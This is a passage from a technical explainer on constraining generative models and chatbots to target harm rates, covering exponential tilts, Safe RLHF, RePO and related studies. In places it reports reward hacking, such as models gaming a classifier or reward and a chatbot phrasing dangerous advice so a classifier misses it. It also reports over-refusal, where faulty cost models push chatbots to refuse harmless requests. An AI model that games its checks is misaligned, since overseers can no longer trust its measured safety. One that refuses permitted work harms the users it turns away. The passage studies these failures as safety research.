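Neither method accurately estimated how much electricity an appliance was using at a given moment. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of exactly 1. Posterior regularization had errors between 0.83 and 0.91, and latent melding between 0.77 and 0.89, so population information improved the summaries much more than the moment-to-moment estimates.

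### FRESH: simulated patients matched to published trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have detailed records of some patients and only published summaries of others. *FRESH* (Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a simulator of individual patients to the published results of clinical trials. All five authors work for Unlearn.AI, so they have a commercial interest in the method. They present their case studies as demonstrations and do not present the method as a validated forecasting tool.

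FRESH works in two steps, and each one is an exponential tilt:

1. Match the make-up of the population. The simulator generates many patients, and the method discards those who would not have been eligible for the trial. It then weights the rest so that their average age, sex, health status and so on agree with the trial's published table.
2. Match the outcomes. With the weights fixed, the method tilts each patient's distribution of survival times until the weighted averages agree with the published survival curve.

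A single combined tilt could meet the outcome targets partly by changing the mix of users. Suppose 5% of simulated chatbot users are vulnerable and have a 10% risk of harm, while the others have a 0.1% risk. The overall rate is then 0.595%. A single tilt that lowers this rate to 0.3% also lowers the share of vulnerable users to 4.8%, although nothing in the audit suggests there are fewer of them. Using two steps keeps the share at 5%.

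The outcome step draws a new outcome for a patient from the simulator and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the multipliers and on how the constrained quantities would change. The simulator's probabilities cancel out of this calculation, so the step needs only samples from the simulator. The same procedure could therefore work with a language model that a developer can query but not inspect.

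Fuller and colleagues allow soft constraints, but in their case studies they handle noisy targets by matching the published survival figures exactly many times, with slightly different targets each time. They generate these targets by reconstructing approximate patient records from the published curves, drawing random samples from the records, and recalculating the figures. The spread of the results shows how much the published trial's sampling error matters. A chatbot provider could likewise resample the auditors' labelled sample, recalculating the harm rate and λ each time, to get a range for each score, such as 36% to 64% for the top group above. This is simpler than choosing a penalty or a pooling weight, but it relies on the audit being right on average.

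### A forecast against a held-out result

The main test was to forecast outcomes for patients in the control group of BREAKWATER, a trial in advanced colorectal cancer. All of these patients had the BRAF V600E mutation, which worsens the outlook. Fuller and colleagues calibrated the simulator to two older trials whose patients mostly lacked the mutation. They then selected the simulated patients who had it and weighted them to match BREAKWATER's published table of patient characteristics. The calculation did not use BREAKWATER's outcomes, but these were already public when the team built the analysis.

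| Outcome | Forecast (95% interval) | Published (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival, months | 14.5 (13.0–15.7) | 15.1 (13.7–17.7) |
| Median time without progression, months | 7.7 (7.3–8.2) | 7.1 (6.8–8.5) |
| Alive at 24 months | 22% (18–26%) | 29% (22–36%) |
| No progression at 18 months | 8.5% (6–11%) | 19% (13–27%) |

The medians are close, but the forecast was too pessimistic about long-term outcomes. The forecast fell inside the trial's interval for eight of 11 such statistics, but this is a weak test because the control group had only 243 patients. The published value fell inside the forecast's interval for only three. The 11 statistics are related, and the forecast's intervals leave out differences between trials and the sampling error in BREAKWATER's own results. Even so, anyone who used these 95% intervals to plan a trial would have been overconfident.

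Earlier studies cited in BREAKWATER's protocol provide a simple baseline. Similar patients in those studies had a median survival of about 12 months and a median time without progression of about 7 months. FRESH did better than this baseline on survival but worse on progression.

Calibration matched the simulator to the published figures almost perfectly. For one group in the older trials, for example, the calibrated median survival was 19.7 months and the published figure was 19.8. But those figures described all patients, so they did little to reduce the uncertainty about the small group with the mutation, and the simulator alone had to determine how much worse that group would do. The versions of the simulator with the best overall fit predicted that median survival with the mutation would be 88% of median survival without it, but in real patients it was 45%. The team chose other versions,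 which brought the prediction to 64%, and then trained them further. Five versions trained on different parts of the data forecast median survival of between 13.3 and 15.2 months, and the choice of version accounted for 76% of the variation in forecast median survival.

The other case study compares two treatments for pancreatic cancer tested in separate trials. Median survival differed by about 80 days. FRESH attributed 27 of these to differences between the patients and left 52 that might be due to the treatments. The apparently better treatment had an estimated advantage of 22 days over the first year, with an interval from −4 to 44. Two randomized trials in 2025 found longer survival with the other treatment, though they used a modified version of the apparently better one and somewhat different patients. Anyone comparing the audited harm rates of two chatbots would also have to separate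 differences in users from differences in the chatbots, and could make the same errors.

### Simulated users

*SemaPop* (Qin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help simulate populations. Transport planners need artificial populations whose members have plausible combinations of age, household, job and travel habits. The language model turns survey records into short descriptions of people, or personas, which guide a separate generative model in producing new people. During training, a penalty keeps the share of each characteristic close to its share in the reference population.

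Qin and colleagues compared SemaPop with seven other methods. All of them matched the shares of single characteristics about equally well, with errors between 0.0104 and 0.0119, but they differed widely in how realistic the individuals were. About 74% of the people SemaPop generated had a combination of characteristics that occurred in the reference population, compared with about 52% for the next best methods and under 4% for the worst. Agreement with population figures is therefore weak evidence that simulated individuals are realistic. These results come from an artificial dataset of the Swedish population, so they don't show how well the method would reproduce real people.

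Editing a persona did not always change the simulated behaviour. When the researchers removed references to public transport from the personas of frequent users, those simulated users made 1.5 fewer trips on average. Adding such references to the personas of people who rarely or never used public transport changed almost nothing. A developer who adds "tries to get around safety rules" to an ordinary user's description should check that the simulated user actually tries to.

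Reweighting a difficult test of simulated misuse to forecast real traffic makes the forecast less precise. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 simulated conversations are high-risk, and the developer weights them down to their real share of 0.1%. The effective sample size is still about 1,000. If the developer instead simulates typical traffic, with two high-risk conversations among 2,000, and weights them up to half, it falls to eight. Simulating too many dangerous users and weighting them down is therefore much better than the reverse. Any error in the audited share still carries over in full, so a share that is 20% too high makes the forecast of harm from those users 20% too high.

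The constraints should apply only to the users, not to the chatbot's responses. A developer could follow FRESH's two steps by first matching who the users are and then how they behave, for example how often they rephrase a request after a refusal. If the developer also tilted the responses until the simulated harm rate equalled the audited one, the simulation would produce that rate whatever the chatbot did, so it could no longer show whether an update had made the chatbot safer.

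No weighting can add behaviour that the simulator never produces. Fuller and colleagues had to drop two published targets, for progression at 42 and 48 months, because none of their simulated patients went longer than 40.2 months without progressing. If no simulated user tries a particular way around the safeguards, the forecast will contain no harm from it, however well the weighted population matches the audit.

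## Changing what a deployed model generates to meet a rate

The constraint now acts on the chatbot's distribution of responses instead of on estimates about its users. The original model gives each response x a probability p(x). The constraint feature φ(x) is 1 if a harm classifier labels the response harmful and 0 if not, so its expected value is the harm rate as measured by the classifier. The distribution closest to p that meets a target rate is again the exponential tilt, p(x)e^(−λφ(x)) divided by a normalizer. The tilt makes all harmful responses to a prompt less likely by the same factor and keeps the harmless ones in the same relative proportions.

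This distribution has a simple formula, but generating text from it is hard because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while the classifier scores the finished response. Tilting each token correctly requires the probability that the response will end up harmful after each possible next token. Developers therefore either train the model to approximate the tilted distribution or check finished responses before sending them.

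### Training a model toward a chosen share

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied this kind of constraint to language models. Their method first finds the multipliers by sampling many texts from the original model, weighting each one by the exponential of its constrained features, and adjusting the multipliers until the weighted averages match the targets.

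The algorithm then trains a copy of the model to imitate the tilted distribution. For each sampled text, it divides the text's probability under the tilted distribution by its probability under the model that produced it. The higher this ratio, the more strongly training raises the text's probability in the copy. Whenever the copy gets closer to the tilted distribution than the model that supplies the samples, the copy replaces that model as the source of samples.

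The main test used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, after further training on Wikipedia biographies. Khalifa and colleagues constrained the share of women in one experiment and four professions together in another:

| Biographies about | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
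| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Business and sports are the most relevant cases because their shares had to fall, as a harm rate would. Training closed about 80% of the gap to the target for each. In other experiments, the target was for every biography to be about one profession, but 7% to 25% of the generated biographies weren't. The tilted distribution meets such targets, but the trained model only approximates that distribution.

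Staying close to the original model matters because a target rate is easy to meet on its own. For example, a chatbot that sends everyone the same refusal has a harm rate of zero. When Khalifa and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive text without penalizing departures from the original model, it produced phrases such as "highest quality performance performance performance".

### Two ways to train toward the target

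Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, propose two training losses, which are quantities to minimize during training. The losses apply to language models and to several kinds of models for images and proteins.

The "relax" loss replaces the hard constraint with a penalty:

(E_q[φ(x)] − b)² + ρ KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the model in training, p is the original, b is the target rate and ρ sets how much closeness to the original counts. Each round of training has four steps:

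1. Generate a batch of responses with the current model and label them.
2. Estimate the squared miss. Square the difference between the batch's harmful share and b, then subtract the amount that chance variation adds on average.
3. Estimate the KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and average over the batch.
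4. Combine the two estimates and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total.

The subtraction in step 2 matters for rare harms. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the harmful share in a batch of 500 has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the loss would on average show a miss even though the model was on target.

The relax loss is a soft constraint with a squared penalty. Its ideal solution is still an exponential tilt, but it misses the target by ρ/2 times the multiplier. A ρ that works for common outcomes can be far too large for rare ones. If a model's harm rate is 0.21% and the target is 0.1%, the squared miss is only about one in a million, so with ρ = 0.01 the ideal solution would lower the rate only to 0.18%. In their simulations of rare events, Smith and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the constraint so that the initial miss is always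 1.

The "reward" loss calculates the multiplier before training starts:

1. Generate a large sample of responses with the original model and find the harmful share, y.
2. Calculate λ. For a single rate, λ = ln[y(1 − b) / ((1 − y)b)]. If y is 0.21% and b is 0.1%, λ is 0.74.
3. Give every harmful response a reward of −λ and every harmless one a reward of zero.
4. Train the model to maximize its average reward minus its KL divergence from the original.

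The last step is ordinary reward fine-tuning, the technique developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. For any reward r(x), let p_r be the original model tilted by e^(r(x)), with normalizer Z. Writing out the definitions gives

E_q[r(x)] − KL(q ‖ p) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ p_r).

Since Z doesn't depend on q, the left side is largest when q equals p_r. With the reward −λφ(x), p_r is the distribution that posterior regularization would choose. Researchers have found this identity several times. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reward as evidence that updates the original model, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same formula through statistical physics and reinforcement learning. In the reward loss, the target rate determines the reward, whereas developers usually choose a reward and get whatever harm rate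 results.

Khalifa and colleagues aim at the same tilted distribution but measure the distance to it with KL(p_r ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p_r). Both would give the same answer if the model could match the target perfectly.

### Tests on stories, images and proteins

Smith and colleagues tested both losses on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. They asked it for children's stories about characters with a given profession. Only 18% of the stories about a lawyer featured a woman. Asking the model for male and female characters with roughly equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions but left much of it in place. They then trained the model toward equal shares of men and women for eight professions, which took about six hours on one chip.

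Khalifa and colleagues' method reduced the average imbalance by about 81%. The reward loss did slightly better at the same distance from the original model. The relax loss reduced the imbalance by up to 94%, but moved the model further from the original. A simple program guessed each character's gender from pronouns, titles and first names, so these results depend on its accuracy.

Smith and colleagues also tested six professions that they had left out of training. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. Most of the prompts that chatbot users write will not have been in the training data either, so a provider has to measure the harm rate again on new traffic after training.

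In other tests, models met the targets more closely but produced more faulty outputs. One image model had generated too many lions and too few wolves and foxes. Training with the relax loss cut its distance from equal shares of six animals by two thirds, but about 8% of its pictures then showed none of the six, and some blended several animals. A protein model generated structures whose make-up was nearly five times closer to that of natural proteins, but more of the designs were unusable. An exact tilt would cause few such faults, because it keeps the relative probabilities of outputs with the same label. The faults come from the approximation, so a provider also has to check the quality of harmless responses after training.

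The relax loss works better with many constraints. In simulations, it removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, while the reward loss usually failed with more than 30. The reward loss works only if the starting sample can be reweighted to match every target, which becomes unlikely as the number of targets grows. With a single harm rate, this is a problem only if the sample contains no harmful responses. Smith and colleagues suggest trying the reward loss first because it doesn't require a search for a good ρ.

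### How rare the harm can be

None of these tests involved an outcome as rare as a harmful response from a modern chatbot. Smith and colleagues therefore ran simulations with a small generative model whose outputs fell into two groups, and tried to halve the probability of one group. When that group made up 1 in 100 outputs, both losses reduced the error by about 80–90%. At 1 in 1,000, they reduced it by about 50%, and beyond that, control weakened further. Halving the error at 1 in 1,000 would bring the rate from 0.1% to about 0.075%, when the target was 0.05%. (If the reported error is the squared miss, the rate would be about 0.085%.)

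Each batch contained 100 outputs, so at a rate of 1 in 1,000, nine out of ten batches had no example of the outcome. Smith and colleagues expect larger batches to help.

Real harm rates can be much lower. In the earlier example built on OpenAI's figures for suicide and self-harm, 17.5 responses per million were bad, which is 57 times rarer than 1 in 1,000. A batch would need about 5,700 responses to contain as many bad ones as the simulated batches did at 1 in 1,000, and about 57,000 to match those at 1 in 100. Training with the reward loss would also be hard to start. A sample of 100,000 responses would contain fewer than two bad ones on average and would have a 17% chance of containing none, in which case the formula for λ gives no finite value.

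A provider can make the problem easier by training mostly on risky prompts. In the same example, the failure rate among risky prompts is 3.5%, well within the range where the simulations worked. The provider then has to weight the results by how common each kind of prompt is in real traffic, as auditors do with a stratified sample. Training on risky prompts doesn't help with rare failures on prompts that look ordinary.

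Another option is to train a second model to find bad responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, which happens less often as the model improves. Their second model learns to imitate the first model's output distribution, reweighted toward low-reward responses. Training then lowers the probability that the first model produces the responses the second one finds.

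In a test with responses of at most two tokens, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of listed bad words exactly. Standard training soon stopped reducing it much, but their method reduced it far further with almost the same average reward. Tests with models of 135 million and one billion parameters also gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs. These models are tiny by current standards, and Zhao and colleagues expect more difficulty with a model that already rarely misbehaves, because the method trains a second model to be harmful, and that model would then have little to learn from. The developer also has to keep the harmful model secure, and the method reduces bad outputs without aiming for a particular rate.

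### Keeping the mix of prompts fixed

A chatbot provider controls how its model responds but not which prompts users send. The constraint must therefore change the probability of each response to a given prompt without changing how common each prompt is.

Suppose 99% of prompts draw a harmful response with probability 0.0001, and the other 1% do so with probability 0.2. The average harm rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0021, or 0.21%.

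The target is 0.1%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive the solution for a more general problem that also rewards helpfulness. Without that reward, the new probability of response x to prompt c is

q(x | c) = p(x | c) e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(c).

All prompts share one multiplier, λ, but each has its own normalizer, Z(c). Here the required λ is 0.86, which lowers the odds of a harmful response by 58% for every prompt. The model then responds harmfully to risky prompts 9.6% of the time and to ordinary prompts 0.004% of the time, for an average of 0.1%, the target rate.

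A developer could easily make the mistake of tilting prompts and responses together, as if the provider controlled both. The overall rate of 0.21% then requires a λ of only 0.74. The tilted distribution has a harm rate of exactly 0.1%, but part of the reduction comes from making risky prompts less common, with a share of 0.90% instead of 1%. Real users keep sending them at the old rate. On the real mix, risky prompts draw harm 10.6% of the time, and the deployed system has a harm rate of 0.111%:

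| | Original | Prompt mix fixed | Prompts and responses tilted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier λ | 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Assumed share of risky prompts | 1% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Harm on risky prompts | 20% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Harm rate in the calculation | 0.21% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harm rate on the real mix | 0.21% | 0.1% | 0.111% |

The deployed harm rate is close to the target here, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose the 1% of prompts that are risky led to harm 90% of the time and the others never did, for an average harm rate of 0.9%. To halve that average, the joint tilt would mainly give risky prompts less weight in the calculation, and the deployed system would still have a harm rate of 0.82% instead of the target of 0.45%.

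The mistake can be easy to miss because it may involve only one line of code. With the mix of prompts fixed, the calculation of λ uses the average of ln Z(c) over prompts. If the developer uses the logarithm of the average Z(c) instead, the result is the joint tilt. Pooling responses to all prompts and putting their overall harm rate into the simple formula for the reward loss also gives the joint tilt.

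In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) extend the training method of Khalifa and colleagues to models that respond to an input, such as a sentence to translate. The original method can ignore the normalizer because it is the same for every text and only changes the size of the training steps. When the normalizer varies by input, treating it as constant gives some inputs too little weight. In the example above, risky prompts would count about 12% less than they should. Korbak and colleagues therefore estimate a normalizer for each input. When they trained a model to translate number words as digits, the share of translations that used digits rose from 0.6% to about 70%, far more than with a constant normalizer.

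### Filtering, refusing and rerouting

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and check its responses before sending them. In principle, this can reproduce the tilt exactly. The system generates a draft and sends it if the classifier labels it harmless. If the classifier labels it harmful, the system sends it with probability e^(−λ) and otherwise generates a new draft and repeats the check. This is done separately for each prompt, so the prompt mix stays fixed. In the example, it would require about 0.14% more drafts than there are prompts. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) studies sampling at generation time from the kind of target that Khalifa and colleagues define.

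But to hit 0.1% exactly, the provider would have to knowingly send 42% of the drafts its classifier flagged as harmful, which no provider should do. Once a system can check individual responses, the sensible policy is to block every response scored as harmful enough and treat the target rate as an upper limit. The number of harmless responses blocked by mistake then limits how strict the filter can be.

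Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Suppose also that the provider can recognize every risky prompt, and that it has a more cautious model that gives harmful responses to only 2% of them. For a million prompts, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Harmful responses | What happens to harmless requests or responses |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,099 | Nothing |
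| Ideal training to 0.1% | 1,000 | Harmless responses keep their proportions |
| Redraw flagged drafts | 255 | 4,990 harmless drafts get replaced |
| Refuse after a flagged draft | 210 | 4,990 harmless drafts become refusals |
| Refuse all risky prompts | 99 | 8,000 users lose a harmless response |
| Reroute all risky prompts | 299 | All 10,000 risky prompts go to the cautious model |

Redrawing usually still gives the user an answer, but it adds a delay. It leaves slightly more harm than refusing because the classifier can also miss a harmful second draft. Refusing risky prompts removes the most harm, but 80% of those prompts would have received a harmless response. A refusal may also harm a user in crisis, and the table would then undercount the harm. Rerouting gives everyone an answer, though the cautious model may be slower or less helpful.

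By the numbers, intervening at response time is the better option when the provider has a good classifier. The provider doesn't need to find rare failures during training and can change the policy without retraining the model. Training, however, adds no computation to each response, as Smith and colleagues note in their comparison with methods that intervene during generation, and it still works if someone runs the model without the filter. A provider can use both, but it should measure the harm rate of the whole system, because the filter and the training may prevent the same harmful responses.

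### What the classifier misses

Every method so far controls the classifier's labels, so each controls true harm only as well as those labels track harm. How a label is defined can also be somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, counts a prompt as a failure if the maximum estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.4, and another cutoff would give a different rate.

Take the same classifier and the same million prompts. Before training, the classifier flags 0.69% of responses, most of them harmless. If the provider trains the model until the classifier flags only 0.1%, with the prompt mix fixed and a perfect tilt, the results are:

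| Per million responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and harmful | 1,889 | 308 |
| Flagged but harmless | 4,990 | 693 |
| Harmful but not flagged | 210 | 248 |
| All harmful responses | 2,099 | 555 |

The flagged share is 0.1%, but the true harm rate is 0.056%, which is lower than the provider intended. The same change also makes harmless responses that resemble harmful ones 86% rarer. These might include frank answers to questions about suicide prevention, which are some of the most useful responses a chatbot can give.

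The harmful responses that the classifier misses become slightly more common, because the tilt moves probability from flagged responses to all the others. The classifier caught 90% of harmful responses before training but catches only 55% afterwards, because training removed mostly the ones it could recognize. The provider therefore can't use the old error rates to audit the new model. Putting them into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a harm rate of −0.45%.

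A model can also learn to satisfy a classifier without doing what the developer wanted. In the translation task, Korbak and colleagues tried a simple form of reward training with no penalty for departing from the original model. The translation model learned to add all the digits at the end of every translation, which met the requirement but ruined the text. A chatbot could similarly learn to phrase dangerous advice in ways the classifier doesn't recognize.

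A KL penalty limits how far training can move the model toward such tricks. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a formula for the loss from using an imperfect reward. For a fixed penalty strength, the loss is proportional to the KL divergence from the model tilted by the imperfect reward to the model tilted by the true one. A provider can't calculate this loss without knowing the true reward, but it can have people label a random sample of the trained model's responses, including those the classifier passed.

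## When the average is met and single responses are still harmful

A chatbot can meet its target rate and still give some people harmful responses. If developers average a harm score that can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. With a 0-or-1 harm label, nothing can offset a harmful response, but most of the harm may fall on a few users or prompts, which the average doesn't show.

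### How Safe RLHF caps an average

The usual form of reward fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is.

Crowdworkers produced the cost model's training data by ranking responses to the same prompt by harmfulness and labelling each one safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. The cost model learns to give unsafe responses a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero. It also learns to give the more harmful of two responses the higher cost, so a response at −10 is rated much safer than one at −1, although both count as safe.

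Dai and colleagues first set the goal of maximizing the average reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at or below zero. They then relax this constraint because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it. Training uses sampled responses, which give a good estimate of an average but can't rule out a rare bad response. The relaxed constraint requires only that the average cost, over prompts and responses together, stay under a cap, which was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

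Each round repeats three steps:

1. Generate responses to a batch of prompts and score them with both models.
2. Adjust the chatbot to increase the average of reward − λ × cost.
3. Update the multiplier with ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α λ_old × (average cost − cap), where α sets the size of the step and the average cost is a moving average over recent batches.

As in posterior regularization, the multiplier λ rises while the average is above the cap and falls once it is below. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harm as well as λ did.

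Three rounds of the method reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. An average constraint can therefore work well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee a reduction like this.

### How very safe responses offset harmful ones

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) derive the ideal solution to this kind of problem in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. It is again an exponential tilt for each prompt, now with the factor exp((reward − λ × cost)/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Because this tilt acts on a graded cost instead of a 0-or-1 label, it favors different responses.

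Suppose a model answers a risky prompt with a flat refusal, a careful answer or a harmful answer. The table ignores the reward. It shows the tilt that brings the average cost down to −3, and a tilt on the 0-or-1 label that leaves the same share of harmful answers:

| Response | Cost | Original | Tilt on cost | Tilt on 0-or-1 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −10 | 20% | 35% | 23% |
| Careful answer | −1 | 50% | 47% | 58% |
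| Harmful answer | 5 | 30% | 19% | 19% |
| Average cost | | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The original model already meets a cap of 0, so λ is zero and 30% of its answers stay harmful. With a cap of −3, the tilt on cost reduces harm, but it also replaces careful answers with refusals because refusals lower the average most.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a cap of 0, but the response with a cost of 5 is unsafe.

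They also produced the problem in training, using prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the cap although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint brought little further improvement, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end.

The training method RePO counts every negative cost as zero. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the safe response no longer offsets the harmful one. If the average of these rectified costs is zero, no response can have a positive cost. RePO rewards helpfulness alone when a response is safe and adds a penalty when it isn't. The penalty's weight never falls, and it grows with the average rectified cost up to a fixed maximum.

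Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method built on an average constraint. The cap was 0, and both starting models are small and old by current standards:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses with cost of 0 or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
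| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic instruction training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost well below the cap, yet almost a quarter of the responses had a positive cost. RePO cut that share to less than a tenth of responses, and the reward model rated its responses as slightly more helpful than those of the starting model.

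The lower rates in the last column reflect different prompts as well as a stricter grader. Of the prompts GPT-4o judged, 418 came from four other collections, on topics such as hate speech and physical safety, and only 100 came from the original test set. The other safety column probably overstates the safety of RePO and Safe RLHF, because both were trained with the cost model that scored the responses. RePO ranks first under both graders, which makes it less likely that it merely learned to get good scores from the cost model.

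The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from rectifying the costs, because RePO also reached a lower average cost than Safe RLHF on both models. A stricter cap on the average might have closed much of the gap. Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF and Llama3.2-3B after RePO had almost the same average cost, about −12.5, and almost the same share of safe responses, about 91%. This is only a hint, since the starting models differ.

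When a model barely meets a cap on average cost, many of its single responses can still exceed the cap. Liu and colleagues preferred a version of their model with an average cost of −0.58, because it met a cap of 0 and had a higher reward than the more cautious version. Its costs had a spread of 16.70. If that is the standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of its responses have a positive cost.

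Developers can avoid cancellation by averaging a 0-or-1 label, as every harm rate does. Concentration remains.

### What an average does guarantee

Suppose the average probability of harm across users is e, and a fraction f of users face a probability of s or more. Those users alone contribute at least f × s to the average, so f × s can't exceed e. It follows that

f ≤ e/s.

This is Markov's inequality, and it needs no assumption about who the users are or how the chatbot works. For a rate of 0.1% and 100,000 users, it gives these limits:

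| Probability of harm | Largest possible share of users | Users out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 10% | 10,000 |
| 10% or more | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50% or more | 0.2% | 200 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 |

Each limit is a worst case, reached only if everyone else faces no risk. Real systems can come close. In the earlier example with a fixed mix of prompts, meeting a 0.1% target left 1% of prompts with a 9.6% chance of a harmful response. The bound allows at most 1.04% of prompts to have a chance that high.

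The bound applies only to the unit that the provider averaged over. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, the bound limits the share of risky responses, not the share of users at risk. A user who receives 50 responses a week, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, has a 4.9% chance of receiving at least one harmful response that week. To limit the risk to users, the provider has to average over users and state the period the average covers.

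*Beyond Average Safety* applies similar reasoning to fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. A common safeguard limits the average increase in the model's loss on a set of safety examples. The paper shows that a model can satisfy this limit while getting much worse on a small subset, if many easy examples keep the average low. Its alternative, a chance constraint, limits how often the increase in loss may exceed a threshold. For a chatbot, a similar constraint could require that at most 0.01% of prompts have a 10% or higher chance of a harmful response.

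Checking this takes more work than checking an average, because the provider has to run each prompt many times. If a prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful response, 22 attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one.

### Why a cap of zero is hard to meet

If the cap e is 0, then e/s is 0 for every s, so no group of users, however small, can face any risk. RePO's rectified costs rely on the same fact.

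Training is unlikely to produce a model that never gives a harmful response. A language model normally gives some probability to almost every possible text, and no finite multiplier can bring that probability to zero. Peng and colleagues call the search for a model that never gives an unsafe response "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". They also note that the usual theory of multipliers will probably not apply. It requires a solution with harm strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

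Testing can't confirm a rate of zero either. If a million randomly sampled responses are all harmless, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is still about three per million.

A cap of zero is also dangerous when the harm classifier makes mistakes, because the chatbot must avoid every response the classifier wrongly flags. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports many such mistakes in Safe RLHF's cost model. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock. The chatbot replied that this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith, and the cost model scored the reply as unsafe.

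Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the rankings. When crowdworkers rank two safe responses, training raises the cost of the less safe one. Since k responses to one prompt yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero.

Pandit and colleagues then had human experts review 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The cost model rated only 94 of them as safe and rejected at least 628 that the experts considered safe. Peng and colleagues, using other prompts, found that the cost model accepted about 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses. These results are hard to reconcile, so the true error rate is unclear. If it is close to what Pandit and colleagues found, a chatbot that met a cap of zero would refuse a large share of harmless requests.

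A more realistic option is to limit the probability of harm for each prompt without requiring it to be zero. In the earlier example, a limit of 1% would require a multiplier of 3.2 for the risky prompts and leave the ordinary ones unchanged. The average harm rate would fall to 0.02%. The provider would have to find every prompt that exceeds the limit and use a separate multiplier for each.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses requirements of this kind during fine-tuning. In one of its tasks, a model must choose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, calling a tool, and telling the user that the necessary tool is unavailable. For each training example, the log-probability of the correct choice must exceed a minimum, and that of each wrong choice must stay below a maximum. These requirements cover only the training examples, so the model can still fail on other prompts.

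### Stronger guarantees than an average on the training data

Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen an average constraint without requiring perfection. They protect against different failures:

| Constraint | What holds if it succeeds | Prompts covered | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence average | The average cost is under the cap, with a chosen probability | New prompts from the same source as the test prompts | Cancellation and concentration |
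| Fixed penalty on the average | The average cost exceeds the cap by at most a chosen amount | The mix of prompts used in training | Cancellation and concentration |
| Rectified penalty | No response has a positive cost | The mix of prompts used in training | Harm that the cost model misses |
| Limit for each example | Every example meets its own limit | The training examples | Failures on any other prompt |
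| Limit on the worst tail | The average over the worst cases is under the limit | The mix of prompts used in training | A few very bad cases within the tail |

No published study seems to have compared these constraints on a current commercial chatbot. Even in 2026, the main comparisons used language models with at most seven billion parameters.

### High-confidence constraints

The average cost on a sample of prompts can be under the cap by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF:

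1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
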